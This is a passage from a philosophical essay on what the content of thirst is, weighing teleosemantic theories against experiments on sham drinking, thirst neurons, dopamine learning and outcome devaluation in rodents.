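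Teleosemanticists usually illustrate this problem with frogs. A frog flicks out its tongue at any small, dark, moving thing, which in a pond is often a fly. The signal in its brain could mean that there is a fly, or food, or just a small dark moving thing. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, describes how the best-known answers lead to extremes. For Millikan, the signal means whatever has to be present for the tongue-flick to benefit the frog. But a poisonous fly doesn't benefit the frog, so the signal should apparently mean a fly that isn't poisonous, and should rule out everything else that could go wrong too. For Karen Neander, the signal means the features that trigger it, but the pattern of light on the frog's retina also triggers it. With thirst, the corresponding extremes are a desire to have grandchildren and a desire to twitch a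 muscle in the throat.

Bergman requires the conditions that give a signal its content to differ from those for other signals in the same family, which excludes background conditions such as oxygen in the air. By similar reasoning, thirst in particular can't be for survival or reproduction, including having grandchildren, because hunger and fear serve those ends too. This still leaves all five candidates.

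### Ways to choose a link

Papineau's solution is to ask what each part of an animal contributes. The heart helps to deliver oxygen, but if no oxygen arrives because the lungs have failed, the heart has still done its job. Its *specific function* is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have when we treat it as one part of the body. Papineau says the specific function of his desire for water is likewise to get water into his body, which it can do even if his stomach is malfunctioning. This rules out restored water balance as the desire's content, because that depends on other organs. It also counts against relief and pleasure, if the animal feels them only as a result of getting the water.

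It is less clear whether the test selects drinking or being filled, because "into my body" fits both. Suppose the water runs out through an opening in a deer's gullet. We could blame the gullet, whose job is to carry water down, and say that the thirst did its job when the deer swallowed. But if the deer's legs give way before it reaches the stream, we could equally blame the legs and say that the thirst did its job once the deer tried to walk, though nobody would call that thirst satisfied. Papineau could avoid this result by treating the thirst, the legs and the gullet as one system for getting water. What the deer wants would then depend on how we divide the deer into parts, and biologists divide animals differently for different purposes.

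Bergman has a related objection about the frog. Nothing else in the frog checks whether flies are poisonous, so catching only harmless flies seems to be part of the specific function of its fly-catching system. Similarly, whether a deer's thirst is specifically for *fresh* water would depend on whether something else, such as its sense of taste, has the job of rejecting salt.

Another approach is to take the desire's content to be the furthest effect that the animal's beliefs guide it towards. The deer's beliefs guide it to the stream and its mouth to the water. Once it has swallowed, beliefs play no further part, because the gut absorbs the water unaided. By this test, the deer wants to drink, which explains why it sounds odd to say that it wants diluted blood. But a marathon runner who knows some physiology might choose a salty drink to restore her water balance, and her thirst would then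 have a different content from the deer's. It seems more natural to say that she is thirsty like anyone else and also has another desire.

The test also fits badly with Papineau's theory, in which a desire's function comes first and helps to give beliefs their content. We would need to identify what guides the deer without relying on what its beliefs are about. We could look at which effects it adjusts its behaviour to secure. If it stops drinking when its stomach feels full, that might count as guidance towards being full, or it might just be a reflex.

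We could also compare the drinks that helped earlier deer with the ones that didn't, and choose the effect that made the difference. A deer that drank sea water and filled its stomach was still worse off. Another that licked dew from leaves may have benefited without ever filling its stomach. The drinks that helped got usable water to the tissues, so this method selects restored water balance, or being filled in Plato's demanding sense of moistening what was dry. This is a good account of why thirst evolved, but Ganson's distinction between what an appetite serves and what it seeks is a problem for it as an account of what a deer wants. A teleosemanticist may reply that wanting something doesn't require having it in mind, but then we need some other reason to think that the deer wants the balance and doesn't merely benefit from it.

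### Artiga's rule

Artiga's main example, a dragonfly that hunts mosquitoes, raises the same problem as the frog. He traces the problem to two sources. First, the dragonfly's signal has many causes, including the mosquito and the pattern of light on the dragonfly's eye. Second, the mosquito has many properties, such as being small and being nutritious. Artiga thinks Millikan's appeal to consumers resolves the first of these. The muscles that steer the dragonfly have the function of catching prey, and the presence of a mosquito explains how they managed this in the past, while the light explains only how the signal arose.

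Artiga proposes a new rule for choosing among the properties a signal might represent. The signal represents the property that best explains why the others occur together. Being a mosquito explains why something is small, winged and nutritious, but being small doesn't explain why it is nutritious. We can list all the pairs in which one property explains another and see which property explains the most. Artiga also applies the rule to honeybees, which collect water to cool their nests. A forager's brain state might represent a liquid, something that evaporates, or H2O. Being H2O explains why the stuff is a liquid that evaporates and cools the nest, so the state represents water.

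If we apply the rule to the effects of thirst, it selects drinking. The deer's drinking explains why its stomach fills, why it feels pleasure and relief, and why its blood is diluted, and none of these explains why it drank on that occasion. But the rule will always favour earlier links in a chain of causes, because they explain the later ones. It would therefore select the movement of the deer's throat over drinking, since that movement explains the swallowing and everything after it. Artiga needs the consumer to remove the unwanted links before he applies his rule, but a desire's effects come after the consumer has acted, so the consumer doesn't remove them. He allows that his account may need amending for beliefs and desires.

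The rule helps identify which substance the deer wants. Thirst led earlier deer to something that was clear, wet and drinkable because it was water, so thirst is for water rather than for clear liquids in general. But the rule doesn't tell us whether the deer wants to swallow the water or to have it in its body.

On Manolo Martínez's view, which Artiga criticises, the frog's signal represents the whole cluster of properties that some natural mechanism keeps together. By analogy, thirst might be for drinking, filling, relief and balance all together. This content is definite, but it implies that the deer with the opening in its gullet doesn't get what it wants, even if it swallows with great pleasure and its thirst stops for an hour.

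### Living with several contents

Bergman thinks we should stop looking for a single content in simple creatures. He compares the frog's signal to a vague word like "bald". No fact settles exactly how few hairs make a man bald, but the word is useful because it clearly doesn't apply to someone with a full head of hair. Similarly, the frog's signal may mean a fly or a small dark thing, but it certainly doesn't mean a distant helicopter. Teleosemanticists can't agree even on which answer a good theory ought to give, and Bergman thinks the best explanation is that no single answer is right. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, adds that each possible content can set its own standard, so a signal can be correct in one respect and incorrect in another.

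He applies this to signals about the world, not desires, but it suits thirst rather well. An ordinary drink meets every standard, while a dry stream bed meets none. The deer with the opening in its gullet gets what it wants in only one respect, and there may be no further question about whether its thirst was *really* satisfied.

Artiga objects that the indeterminacy wouldn't be limited to frogs. Many unconscious states of the human brain would lack definite contents too, which is hard to reconcile with the way cognitive science explains what they do. Human thirst is a good test, since it probably has much the same evolutionary history as a deer's. Bergman argues that human beliefs and desires avoid the problem because they take part in inferences. This may be true of a patient who reasons that she needn't drink because a drip will do, since her reasoning distinguishes having water inside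 her from swallowing it. It's harder to see how it helps with someone who feels thirsty and reaches for a glass without thinking. The argument from disagreement is also weaker than it looks, because people can disagree for a long time about a question that has an answer.

### Hunger, thirst and what they serve

Matthen agrees that hunger has a biological function but thinks its content is simply to eat. Hunger serves *homeostasis*, the maintenance of a bodily quantity (here, stored energy) at a set level. Some homeostasis is automatic, as when a cold animal shivers. Feeding can't be automatic, because an animal has to look for food, and it can't do that while it is sleeping or hiding. So the body produces a desire to eat, which competes with other desires for control of what the animal does.

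The body might instead have signalled that energy is low and left the animal to work out what to do. Matthen replies that there is no single fact to signal. People get hungry at their usual mealtimes, when they smell good food, and even when they wrongly believe they ate less than usual at their last meal. Hunger often comes before any shortage. It also has to stop before stored energy recovers, because digestion is slow and an animal that waited would keep eating for hours. Matthen concludes that hunger is a *sensory desire*. It comes from the body's sensors, as perception comes from the eyes and ears, but it serves only to motivate eating.

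The philosopher Timothy Schroeder, by contrast, attributes a standing desire for energy balance to the hypothalamus, a region of the brain, and treats hunger as derived from that desire. Matthen objects that it is the animal that is hungry, and that a desire belonging to its hypothalamus isn't the animal's own desire.

Thirst mostly fits Matthen's account. He lists several triggers, including a fall in the fluid outside the body's cells, a rise in the concentration of that fluid and a loss of blood volume. Eating, stress, company and the time of day also make animals thirsty. The common effect of these triggers is an urge to drink. Mealtime thirst is an awkward case for the view that thirst is always for water balance, because some of the water helps animals to chew and swallow.

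Matthen adds that thirst serves less than hunger to maintain a good pattern over time, and more to respond to conditions that call for an "intake of water". But "intake" is as ambiguous as Papineau's "into my body", since earlier animals could get much water inside them only by swallowing it. Matthen's case for eating as the content of hunger rests partly on his claim that eating itself rewards a hungry animal. Experiments can test whether swallowing rewards a thirsty animal in the same way.

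If Matthen is right, step 3 is too simple. Hunger has the function of maintaining energy balance, but it isn't a desire for energy balance. A teleosemanticist could answer that hunger also has the more specific function of getting the animal to eat, and that the specific function determines content. That answer again depends on how we divide the animal into parts.

### A thirst with no history

Swampman, the accidental copy of a human being, has no ancestors, so selection hasn't given any part of him a function. Suppose he crawls to a stream, drinks and lies down. Teleosemantics implies that he didn't want water, or anything else. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) calls the conclusion that such a creature's states have no content "an arguably bad result". The conclusion seems especially bad for thirst, because Swampman presumably feels as thirsty as the man he duplicates.

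Papineau can accept the conclusion because he holds that a state with the same conscious feel could have represented something different, or nothing at all. Swampman could therefore feel exactly as a thirsty man feels without wanting anything. This is hard to reconcile with Matthen's view that to feel hungry is to be hungry, and that hunger is a desire to eat. If thirst works the same way, Swampman can't have the feeling without the desire.

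Many teleosemanticists also question how much weight our reaction to Swampman should carry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they usually want to say what desires are, which may differ from how we recognise them. People could recognise water before anyone knew its chemistry. A liquid might look and taste like water without being water, and Swampman's state might likewise resemble thirst without being thirst. This reply would be stronger if ancestry explained a thirsty man's behaviour as chemistry explains water's, but Swampman behaves exactly like the man without having any ancestry.

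Others change the theory of function. On *systemic* theories, which the philosopher Robert Cummins defended, a part's function depends on what it contributes to the whole system, and its history doesn't matter. Swampman's thirst would then have a function immediately, since it gets him to drink and so keeps him alive. But drinking does this by filling his stomach and diluting his blood, so we would still have to choose which of these effects his thirst is a desire for. Systemic theories also make it harder to explain how a damaged part can have a function it can't perform, and we relied on such functions to allow for desires that are never satisfied.

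A more modest answer is to count learning as a kind of selection. Swampman would then acquire desires once his first few drinks had taught him where to go, but the thirst that first drove him to the stream would still not have been a desire for anything.

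## Experiments that separate the effects of drinking

An experimenter can give an animal one of the usual effects of drinking without the others, for example by draining off what it swallows or by putting water straight into its stomach. The experimenter then observes whether the animal stops drinking, goes on drinking, or comes back for more of what it got. The effect that makes an animal stop drinking isn't necessarily the one that brings it back the next day, and either may differ from what the animal wanted.

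### Water in the mouth only

In 1939 Bellows experimented on dogs whose swallowed water ran out through a tube. Physiologists call this *sham drinking*. The dogs absorbed no water, but they still stopped drinking for a time.

In the preprint *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026) recorded from brain cells that promote thirst while mice sham drank. Sham drinking reduced the mice's thirst and rapidly quietened the cells. The more water the mice took, the more the cells quietened, and the cells stayed quiet for tens of minutes after the mice stopped. Water had to pass through the mouth to have this effect, as neither licking nor swallowing alone was enough.

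The effect faded when the mice sham drank repeatedly, which suggests that it was learned. This weakens what otherwise looks like good evidence that thirst is for drinking, or for the sensations of drinking. Experiments with very salty water showed that the learning can go in both directions. Liu and colleagues conclude that the quick relief a drink brings is a learned prediction of the state the body will soon be in.

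This makes Bellows's result harder to interpret. A dog that is new to the operation has always rehydrated after swallowing, so it may stop because its brain treats water in the mouth as a sign that water is on the way. Experienced sham drinkers are more informative, but their continuing thirst doesn't settle whether they want something more than to drink. A mouse that wanted only to drink would get what it wanted every time, but its desire could persist even while it was satisfying it, as in Matthen's organism that is always hungry and always eating.

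### Water in the stomach only

In 1957 Miller, Sampliner and Woodrow compared giving rats water by stomach tube with letting them drink it by mouth. Both reduced the rats' thirst, but drinking by mouth reduced it more. Drinking by mouth therefore reduces thirst in some way that filling the stomach doesn't, at least in the short term.

Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, report that earlier attempts to make animals work for water delivered straight to the stomach had failed. The animals may not want to be filled with water except by drinking it. Or they may want it but never connect it with what they did, because they can't taste water from a tube and it takes about ten minutes to start changing the blood.

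People can at least say what they notice. In *Thirst following water deprivation in humans*, Rolls, Wood and Rolls (1980) kept volunteers from drinking for 24 hours and then gave them water. The volunteers drank 65% of their total in the first two and a half minutes, then slowed down sharply. Their thirst eased before the water had significantly diluted their blood, and they attributed the slowing to a full stomach. This explains why they slowed down, but it doesn't show what they had wanted. For example, a guest who stops eating cake because he is full may have wanted only the taste.

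The volunteers also reported a dry mouth with an unpleasant taste. Defenders of the view that thirst is a desire for relief could say it is a desire to get rid of this sensation. But Bellows and a colleague reported, also in 1939, that dogs drank normal amounts after losing the nerve supply to the mouth and throat. If those dogs couldn't feel a dry mouth, they weren't drinking to get rid of one. A dog with intact nerves might still want relief, but it would be odd if dogs with and without those nerves drank the same amount for such different reasons.

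### Air, cold metal and light

Hendry and Rasche found in 1961 that thirsty rats will lick at a stream of air. Rats as young as 18 days do it too. Pups that had never had a water bottle licked a tube that gave them air more than their littermates licked one that didn't, so the habit doesn't depend on experience with bottles. Mendelson and Chillag reported in 1970 that cold metal also rewards thirsty rodents, which lick it eagerly.

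Air and dry metal add no water to the body, so these results suggest that a thirsty rat wants a sensation. People seem to value the same sensation. Monell's *Cold and Bubbly* describes experiments in which cold drinks reduced people's thirst more than drinks at room temperature, and bubbles increased the effect. Sweetness, astringency and mild acidity made no difference.

A rat might instead lick cold metal because coolness in the mouth has usually come with water. Even pups reared without a bottle could have learned this, because they have had milk. A rat that expects water from the metal should give up after enough disappointments, whereas one that wants the coolness for itself should carry on for as long as the metal stays cold. A rat could also want both the coolness and the water.

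Stimulating the tongue with light instead of liquid would also remove the sensation of coolness. Zocchi and colleagues (2017) used mice whose taste cells thought to detect water also responded to light. They reported that, when thirsty, these mice licked at a light that activated the cells, with no liquid present. But in *Physiological and Behavioral Responses to Optogenetic Stimulation of PKD2L1+ Type III Taste*, Wilson, Vandenbeuch and Kinnamon (2019) activated the same type of cell and saw no sustained drinking. Their mice slightly avoided the light.

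These cells also detect sourness, which could explain the avoidance but makes the drinking harder to explain. *Recent advances in taste transduction and signaling* calls the question unresolved and mentions Zocchi's suggestion that some of the cells carry a separate "water taste". Until someone explains why the results conflict, the light experiments are weak evidence that thirst is a desire for a sensation.

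### Thirst neurons that quieten early

Liu and colleagues recorded cells from a system that earlier work had studied during ordinary drinking. In *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking* (2016), Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues made thirst neurons in mice produce a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active, and measured the glow through an optical fibre. These neurons are in the subfornical organ, a part of the brain that monitors the blood.

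Going without water made these neurons more active. When a mouse got water, their activity started to fall at the first lick, stayed level whenever the mouse paused, and returned to normal just as the mouse stopped drinking. Samples taken five minutes after the mice got water showed no change in blood concentration or volume. Most of these recordings came from only five mice, but the effect was large and consistent.

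Zimmerman and colleagues then looked for the signal responsible. Neither the sight of water nor several hundred licks at an empty bottle affected the neurons. Cold, dry metal in the mouth quietened them, but metal at room temperature didn't. Cold water quietened them more per lick than warm water, which may be why cold drinks seem more refreshing. Very salty water quietened them at first just as fresh water did, but after about a minute their activity rose again.

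That reversal suggested a second signal from further down the digestive tract. Zimmerman, Huey and colleagues (2019), in *A gut-to-brain signal of fluid osmolarity controls thirst satiation*, found that the gut of a mouse measures how much water and salt it contains and quickly signals this to the brain, partly through the vagus nerve. They describe this signal as necessary and sufficient for thirst to subside during normal drinking. It isn't obvious how the signal can be necessary when, in the later preprint, water that never rehydrated the mice kept the neurons quiet for tens of minutes. Perhaps the mouth's signal lasts only while the animal still expects a confirming signal from the gut.

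Short and long pauses in drinking may also involve separate cells. *Distinct CCK-positive SFO neurons are involved in persistent or transient suppression* (2020) describes one group in mice whose activity begins within ten seconds of drinking and starts to fade after about twenty.

Zimmerman's group also used light to silence the thirst neurons. Dehydrated mice didn't drink while the light was on, and started again an average of 113 seconds after it went off. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016), light activated the thirst neurons instead, and mice that had already had enough water licked about 508 times, compared with 3 times for the controls.

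These experiments show what switches drinking on and off, but not what thirst is a desire for. Like the deer on the drug, the mouse whose neurons are silenced would ignore water whichever of the five contents its thirst had. The mouse whose neurons are stimulated could want its water balance restored even though it doesn't need water, if the active neurons make it seem to the mouse that it is short of water.

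### Why stopping isn't the same as getting what one wants

A drink takes ten minutes or more to change the body's overall hydration (UCSF, 2019). So drinking, like eating, needs an earlier signal to stop, even if its only useful result comes later.

A baker has the same problem, because she can't see inside a loaf. She sets a timer and takes the bread out when it rings. If somebody secretly replaced her dough with a stone, she would still open the oven at the same moment. She didn't bake in order to hear the timer ring, so anyone who inferred her aim from what made her stop would be wrong.

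We can infer what a mouse wants from what makes it stop drinking only if it stops because it has what it wants. It might instead stop because it has a sign that what it wants is coming, or because more drinking has become unpleasant. *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation* (2018) reports that people find drinking pleasant at first, especially after severe dehydration, but that the pleasure fades as they drink and drinking too much becomes unpleasant. Since an animal could stop for any of these reasons, even a complete list of the signals that make it stop wouldn't be enough to establish what it wants when it is thirsty.

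Water in the mouth stops mice drinking before they have rehydrated, but this doesn't show that they wanted to drink rather than to rehydrate. On Russell's theory, a desire is for whatever ends the behaviour. At best, the theory would imply that a mouse new to sham drinking wants water in its mouth, and that it wants something else once the effect of that water has faded. It seems wrong to say that the object of its thirst has changed, because the mouse may only have learned that water in the mouth is an unreliable sign of rehydration.

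If the baker finds that her loaves are raw and sets the timer for longer, we have reason to think she cares about the bread. The brain similarly learns to adjust how it interprets water in the mouth according to what happens to the body later, which is evidence that rehydration matters to the system that controls drinking. It is harder to say whether rehydration matters to the mouse, since an oven could also have a self-correcting timer without caring about the bread.

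### Rehydration as a teacher

Another kind of experiment tests which effects of a drink lead an animal to choose it again. Grove and colleagues gave mice two flavoured drinks, grape and lemon-lime. Each lick at one drink made a pump put water into the mouse's stomach, and each lick at the other made it put in strongly salted water. Half the mice got water with grape and half with lemon-lime. Each mouse had three one-hour sessions with each flavour. When the mice were then offered both bottles with the pump off, they strongly preferred the flavour that had come with water.

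The experimenters switched the flavours round, so the preference can't be due to a liking for grape. Both drinks also involved the same licking and swallowing and put a similar volume of liquid in the stomach, so the mice must have learned from what the liquid did to them afterwards. Because one drink improved the mice's condition and the other worsened it, some of the preference may be avoidance of the flavour paired with salt. A comparison with the flavour of a drink that left their condition unchanged would show how much was attraction.

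The delay matters because Matthen doubted that an effect as late as the recovery of blood sugar could teach an animal where to find food. A late reward does seem to teach thirsty mice. Grove and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in the midbrain, which are best known for their role in learning about rewards. About 22% of the cells became active while the mice were licking water, and 39% became active around ten minutes after the mice started drinking. Very salty water produced the early response but not the later one, which also occurred when water was put straight into the stomach.

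To find out whether the second wave mattered, they limited drinking sessions to ten minutes and silenced the dopamine neurons only after taking the bottle away. Those mice didn't learn a preference, but control mice did. So for a mouse to learn the preference, these neurons have to be active while the water is reaching the blood, after the mouse has finished drinking.

This is the best evidence so far for restored water balance, the candidate that Matthen dismissed. It isn't conclusive, because the change that causes an animal to learn a desire need not be what the animal desires. A man who was once ill after eating oysters may find them disgusting from then on. He learned this disgust from the illness, but his earlier desire for oysters wasn't a desire to stay healthy.

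The result is also a problem for Whyte's theory, under which thirst has no content if one effect of drinking ends it and another reinforces the behaviour. In ordinary drinking, signals from the mouth and gut end thirst early, while learning about flavours depends on a later change in the blood. Whyte could reply that the full sequence from mouth to blood both ends thirst and reinforces drinking, but then the experiments would no longer help to choose one part of it as the content of thirst.

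### Two kinds of thirst

"Water balance" covers both the concentration of the blood and its volume. Animals get thirsty when their blood becomes too concentrated, as after a salty meal, and also when they have too little of it, as after bleeding. Zimmerman's group raised the concentration by injecting salt or the sugar alcohol mannitol, and lowered the volume with a substance that draws fluid out of the bloodstream. Both changes activated the thirst neurons, although low volume did so more slowly. Drugs that block the hormone angiotensin abolished the response to low volume but not the response to salt, so the two conditions activate the same neurons by different routes.

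Grove and colleagues found that the activity of the dopamine neurons closely followed the concentration of the blood, and that lowering the blood's volume or pressure affected the neurons much less.

This makes the fifth candidate less definite than it looked. Plain water dilutes overly concentrated blood well, but it replaces lost blood volume less well than slightly salty water does, because much of the plain water moves into the body's cells. So if a thirsty deer wants its balance restored, the stream should satisfy that desire when the deer has eaten too much salt, but may not when it has lost blood. On this view we would have to say there are two desires, or one desire whose satisfaction condition depends on what is wrong.

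Both kinds of shortage act through shared neurons and lead to the same urge, which seems to favour the simpler account that thirst is a single desire for drink. But two desires could also act through the same neurons, so a better test would be to give animals with each kind of shortage a choice between fresh and salty drinks and see whether they learn different preferences.

In Zimmerman's mice, eating fully activated the thirst neurons within 15 minutes, before their blood had become more concentrated. A mouse in that state has no imbalance to correct. Defenders of the fifth candidate would have to say that the mouse wants to *keep* its balance, which requires it to be sensitive to a shortage that hasn't happened yet.

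### One desire, several, or a control system

Being filled with water is the weakest of the five candidates if it means only having a full stomach. Sham drinkers lose their thirst for a while with nothing in the stomach, and very salty water fills the stomach without keeping the neurons' activity low. The candidate does better if being filled means moistening dry tissue, as Plato sometimes suggests, but then it is close to restored balance. Each of the other four has some support but needs an extra assumption to explain some of the results. For example, someone who holds that thirst is a desire to drink can explain Grove's experiment by assuming that the mice always wanted to drink and merely learned which drinks to favour.

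Perhaps the desire to drink has more than one content. A mouse could want the coolness in its mouth, the drink and the recovery that follows, and in nature it would never have to choose between them. Some findings about the brain fit this view. The New York Times' *Why Gulping Down a Cold Drink Feels So Rewarding* (2019) covered a study of mice in which researchers found no links between the neural systems for reward and for monitoring water intake. Grove and colleagues later traced a pathway by which information about the body's water does reach dopamine neurons, so the separation isn't complete. But they also found that a cell's response during licking didn't predict its response afterwards.

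Separate signals don't necessarily mean separate desires, however. Someone who wants to catch a train may watch the clock and listen for the announcement, but she still has only one aim. To show that a mouse has several desires, an experimenter would have to satisfy one fully and find that the mouse still works for another. The licking of cold metal comes close to showing this, but we would need to know that the mouse didn't take the metal for a source of water.

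The third possibility is that thirst is part of a control system, which keeps a quantity near a set level. *Homeostatic reinforcement theory* describes such a system mathematically. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies it to salt, and the same equations work for water. Let *H* be the amount of water in the body and *K* the amount that a drink adds. The *drive*, *D*, grows as *H* moves away from its set level. The reward for a drink is the fall in drive:

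*r* = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K*)

Suppose the drive equals the size of the shortage, and a mouse is 10 units short. A drink that adds 6 units lowers the drive from 10 to 4, so the reward is 6. The model calculates this from the *estimated* effect of the drink, so the reward can come with the first swallow. If the water then runs out through a tube, the true value of *K* is 0, and the reward falls towards 0 as the estimate does. A drink that makes the shortage worse has a negative reward.

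This explains more of the results than the other two accounts. Drinking can stop early because the estimate is usually right. It also explains why sham drinking relieves thirst only for a while, and why a flavour becomes attractive if rehydration follows it. It explains the effect of cold metal less well, unless we suppose coolness raises the estimate.

But the model describes what the system regulates, which may not be what the mouse wants. Matthen's objection to explaining hunger by a desire of the hypothalamus applies here too. The estimate of *K* could be the mouse's own expectation, or just a setting in its brain that makes some drinks more attractive than others.

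A mouse that has learned to choose grape may do so because it expects grape to rehydrate it, or because grape now tastes better to it. Grove's two-bottle test can't distinguish these reasons, since the mouse goes to the same bottle either way. A mouse with the first reason should behave differently from one with the second if rehydration loses its value to them before they next taste the drink.

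## Testing whether an animal acts for an outcome

A mouse that has learned to choose grape may go to the grape bottle out of habit, as people flick a light switch during a power cut. In that case, the sight of the bottle triggers licking because licking has been rewarded before, and the mouse needn't expect anything from it. Asking what the mouse wants from the bottle makes sense only if it goes there to get something.

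The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed in 1990 that we should explain an animal's action by a belief and a desire only if the action meets two criteria:

- it depends on the animal's knowledge that the action causes a certain outcome;
- it depends on how much the animal values that outcome at the time.

Psychologists call an action of this kind *goal-directed*. Even walking towards food may not be goal-directed. Wayne Hershberger gave chicks a food bowl that moved away when they approached and came closer when they backed away. The chicks kept approaching, which suggests that the sight of the food drew them forward whether or not approaching got them food.

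Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks still got food about 30% of the time, perhaps often enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. In *Folk psychology won't go away* (1995), Heyes and Dickinson reply that in such an arrangement the rewards for withdrawing revive the approach. That seems a good answer, because a chick that understood how it was getting food would learn from those rewards to back away.

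### Train, devalue, test

*Outcome devaluation* tests whether an action depends on the outcome's current value. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe an early example from 1981, by Adams and Dickinson. The standard procedure has three steps:

1. **Train.** Hungry rats learn to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
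2. **Devalue.** Away from the lever, the rats eat some pellets and then receive an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them ill. Control rats get the same pellets and the same injection, but at separate times.
3. **Test.** The rats get the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

In the 1981 experiment, the rats that had fallen ill after eating the pellets pressed less than the controls.

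The training gives both groups the same experience of the lever. The illness comes later and elsewhere, so that no rat ever presses the lever and then feels sick. Otherwise it might learn to avoid the lever without giving the pellets a thought. The experimenters withhold the pellets during the test for a similar reason. If pressing produced a disgusting pellet each time, even a rat acting from habit would gradually stop. (Psychologists call this an "extinction test", but they mean that the action goes unrewarded, not that a desire has ended.)

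Withholding the outcome during a test can greatly change the result. In *The Effect of Lesions of the Insular Cortex on Instrumental Conditioning*, Balleine and Dickinson (2000) damaged rats' insular cortex, a brain region involved in taste, and then devalued a food by letting the rats eat their fill of it. The damage weakened the effect of devaluation, but only when the rats had to act without getting the food. When they could taste the food, they didn't need to remember its new value.

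A rat that presses less in the unrewarded test has combined two things it learned separately: that the lever produces pellets, and that the pellets are now disgusting. *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making* (Shea, Krug and Tobler, 2008) explains that a habit can't do this because the habit system stores a value for each action, with little information about which reward the value came from. The goal-directed system represents the outcome separately from its value, so it can distinguish quenching thirst from satisfying hunger.

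If the rat keeps pressing, it may be acting out of habit, or it may be working for an outcome without yet knowing that it has lost its value. Habit is more likely after long training, which tends to make pressing less sensitive to devaluation.

### Illness isn't enough

Balleine and Dickinson tested this in 1991 with thirsty rats that had pressed a lever for sucrose solution in a single session. Some rats got the injection immediately afterwards and others after a delay long enough to prevent an aversion. Within each group, some rats then tasted the sucrose again, while the rest got only water. In the unrewarded test, only the rats that had both fallen ill straight after the sucrose and tasted it again pressed less. *Two Kinds of Motivational State* quotes Balleine and Dickinson as saying that the animals must "have an opportunity to contact the reinforcer after aversion conditioning".

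If the illness had taught the rats that sucrose makes them sick, they shouldn't have needed a second taste. Balleine and Dickinson concluded that the illness only prepares the rat to find sucrose disgusting, and that the rat discovers the disgust by tasting sucrose again, a discovery they call *incentive learning*. A taste of sucrose with no lever present was enough to change what similar rats did, so the rats that kept pressing without a second taste weren't necessarily acting from habit.

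Robert Rescorla trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then made them ill once after they ate one of the foods. These rats did avoid the action that had produced that food, although they hadn't tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the result depends on how close the action is to the reward. In their earlier studies, rats had to press a lever and then push open a flap to reach the drink. The illness immediately made the rats less willing to push the flap but not less willing to press the lever.

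They tested this with 16 thirsty rats that had to perform two actions in order, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain. After a session in which these actions earned sucrose, half the rats got the injection immediately and half got it six hours later. In the unrewarded test, both groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats that had fallen ill right after the session performed the second action less. In another experiment, 16 more rats all got the injection immediately, and half of them tasted sucrose again before the test. Those rats performed the first action less often than the others, but the second action just as often.

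So a rat can keep working towards a drink that it is already reluctant to collect. Balleine and colleagues suggest that signals associated with sucrose, such as the sight of the chain, help to drive the final action before the reward, and that illness immediately stops them from having this effect. The earlier action depends on the value the rat has learned by tasting the sucrose. But they also consider that the two actions may be tied to different features of the sucrose, with the final action tied to the most noticeable ones. If so, "it does this for the sucrose" means something slightly different for each action.

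### Pressing without thirst

Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, used water instead of illness to change how much rats valued a drink. They ran the experiment twice, with 16 rats each time. One set of rats worked for a lemon-flavoured solution of maltodextrin, a carbohydrate, and the other for a sugar solution containing bitter quinine.

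Before any training, half the rats drank their solution on three days when they had gone 22.5 hours without water. The other half drank it on three days when they had had as much water as they wanted. All the rats then learned to press a lever for the solution while thirsty. After the last training session, half of each group got unlimited water and the rest stayed thirsty. The next day, all of them had half an hour with a lever that delivered nothing. With the two sets of rats combined, there were eight in each group:

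| When the rats first drank the solution | State during the test | Presses in the test, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

Rats that were no longer thirsty pressed less only if they had previously drunk the solution while not thirsty. The others' figure of 107% was higher than the thirsty rats', but the difference wasn't statistically reliable. When the lever began to deliver the solution again, the rats that weren't thirsty pressed less, relative to their training rates, than the thirsty ones. So the solution was worth less to them, but they had to taste it while not thirsty to find that out.

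The groups are small, and the result could have another explanation. The rats had learned about the lever and the drink in the same chamber, so perhaps the chamber itself had come to excite some rats more than others. Lopez and colleagues therefore trained more rats to press a lever for one solution and pull a chain for the other. Each rat had drunk one of the solutions while thirsty and the other while not. Twelve of the 36 rats never learned to pull the chain, which left 24. By the end of training, they performed the two actions at almost the same rate, about six times a minute. When they were no longer thirsty, they made fewer responses for the solution they had drunk without thirst than for the other solution. The chamber was the same for both actions, so the rats must have known which action produced which drink.

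If a rat presses a lever to stop feeling thirsty or to restore its water balance, it should press less once that goal is met, whatever it has drunk before. But rats that had drunk the solution only when thirsty kept pressing even when they had plenty of water in their bodies. More plausibly, they had come to want that particular drink and hadn't yet learned that they would enjoy it less when they weren't thirsty. The mouse that prefers grape may go to the grape bottle for a similar reason, although licking is so close to the reward that it may follow the rules for closing actions instead.

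One complication is that both solutions contained carbohydrate, so the rats may have valued them partly as food. Thirst must still have mattered, since rats that had drunk the solution when they weren't thirsty pressed less. Another is that the rats may have learned what to want from the pleasure of drinking, without wanting the pleasure itself, just as someone can go off oysters after being ill. Lopez and colleagues mention the theory that a drink gets its value from how pleasant it is to drink in a given state. They knew of evidence that hunger and a lack of salt change how much rats enjoy tastes, but of no direct evidence that thirst does.

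### Thirst and the desire for a drink

In rats, thirst and the desire for a particular drink can therefore each occur without the other. Lopez and colleagues describe experiments in which Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to work for sucrose solution or dry food pellets, and then made them thirsty instead of hungry. The rats worked harder for the solution than for the pellets only if they had already consumed both rewards while thirsty.

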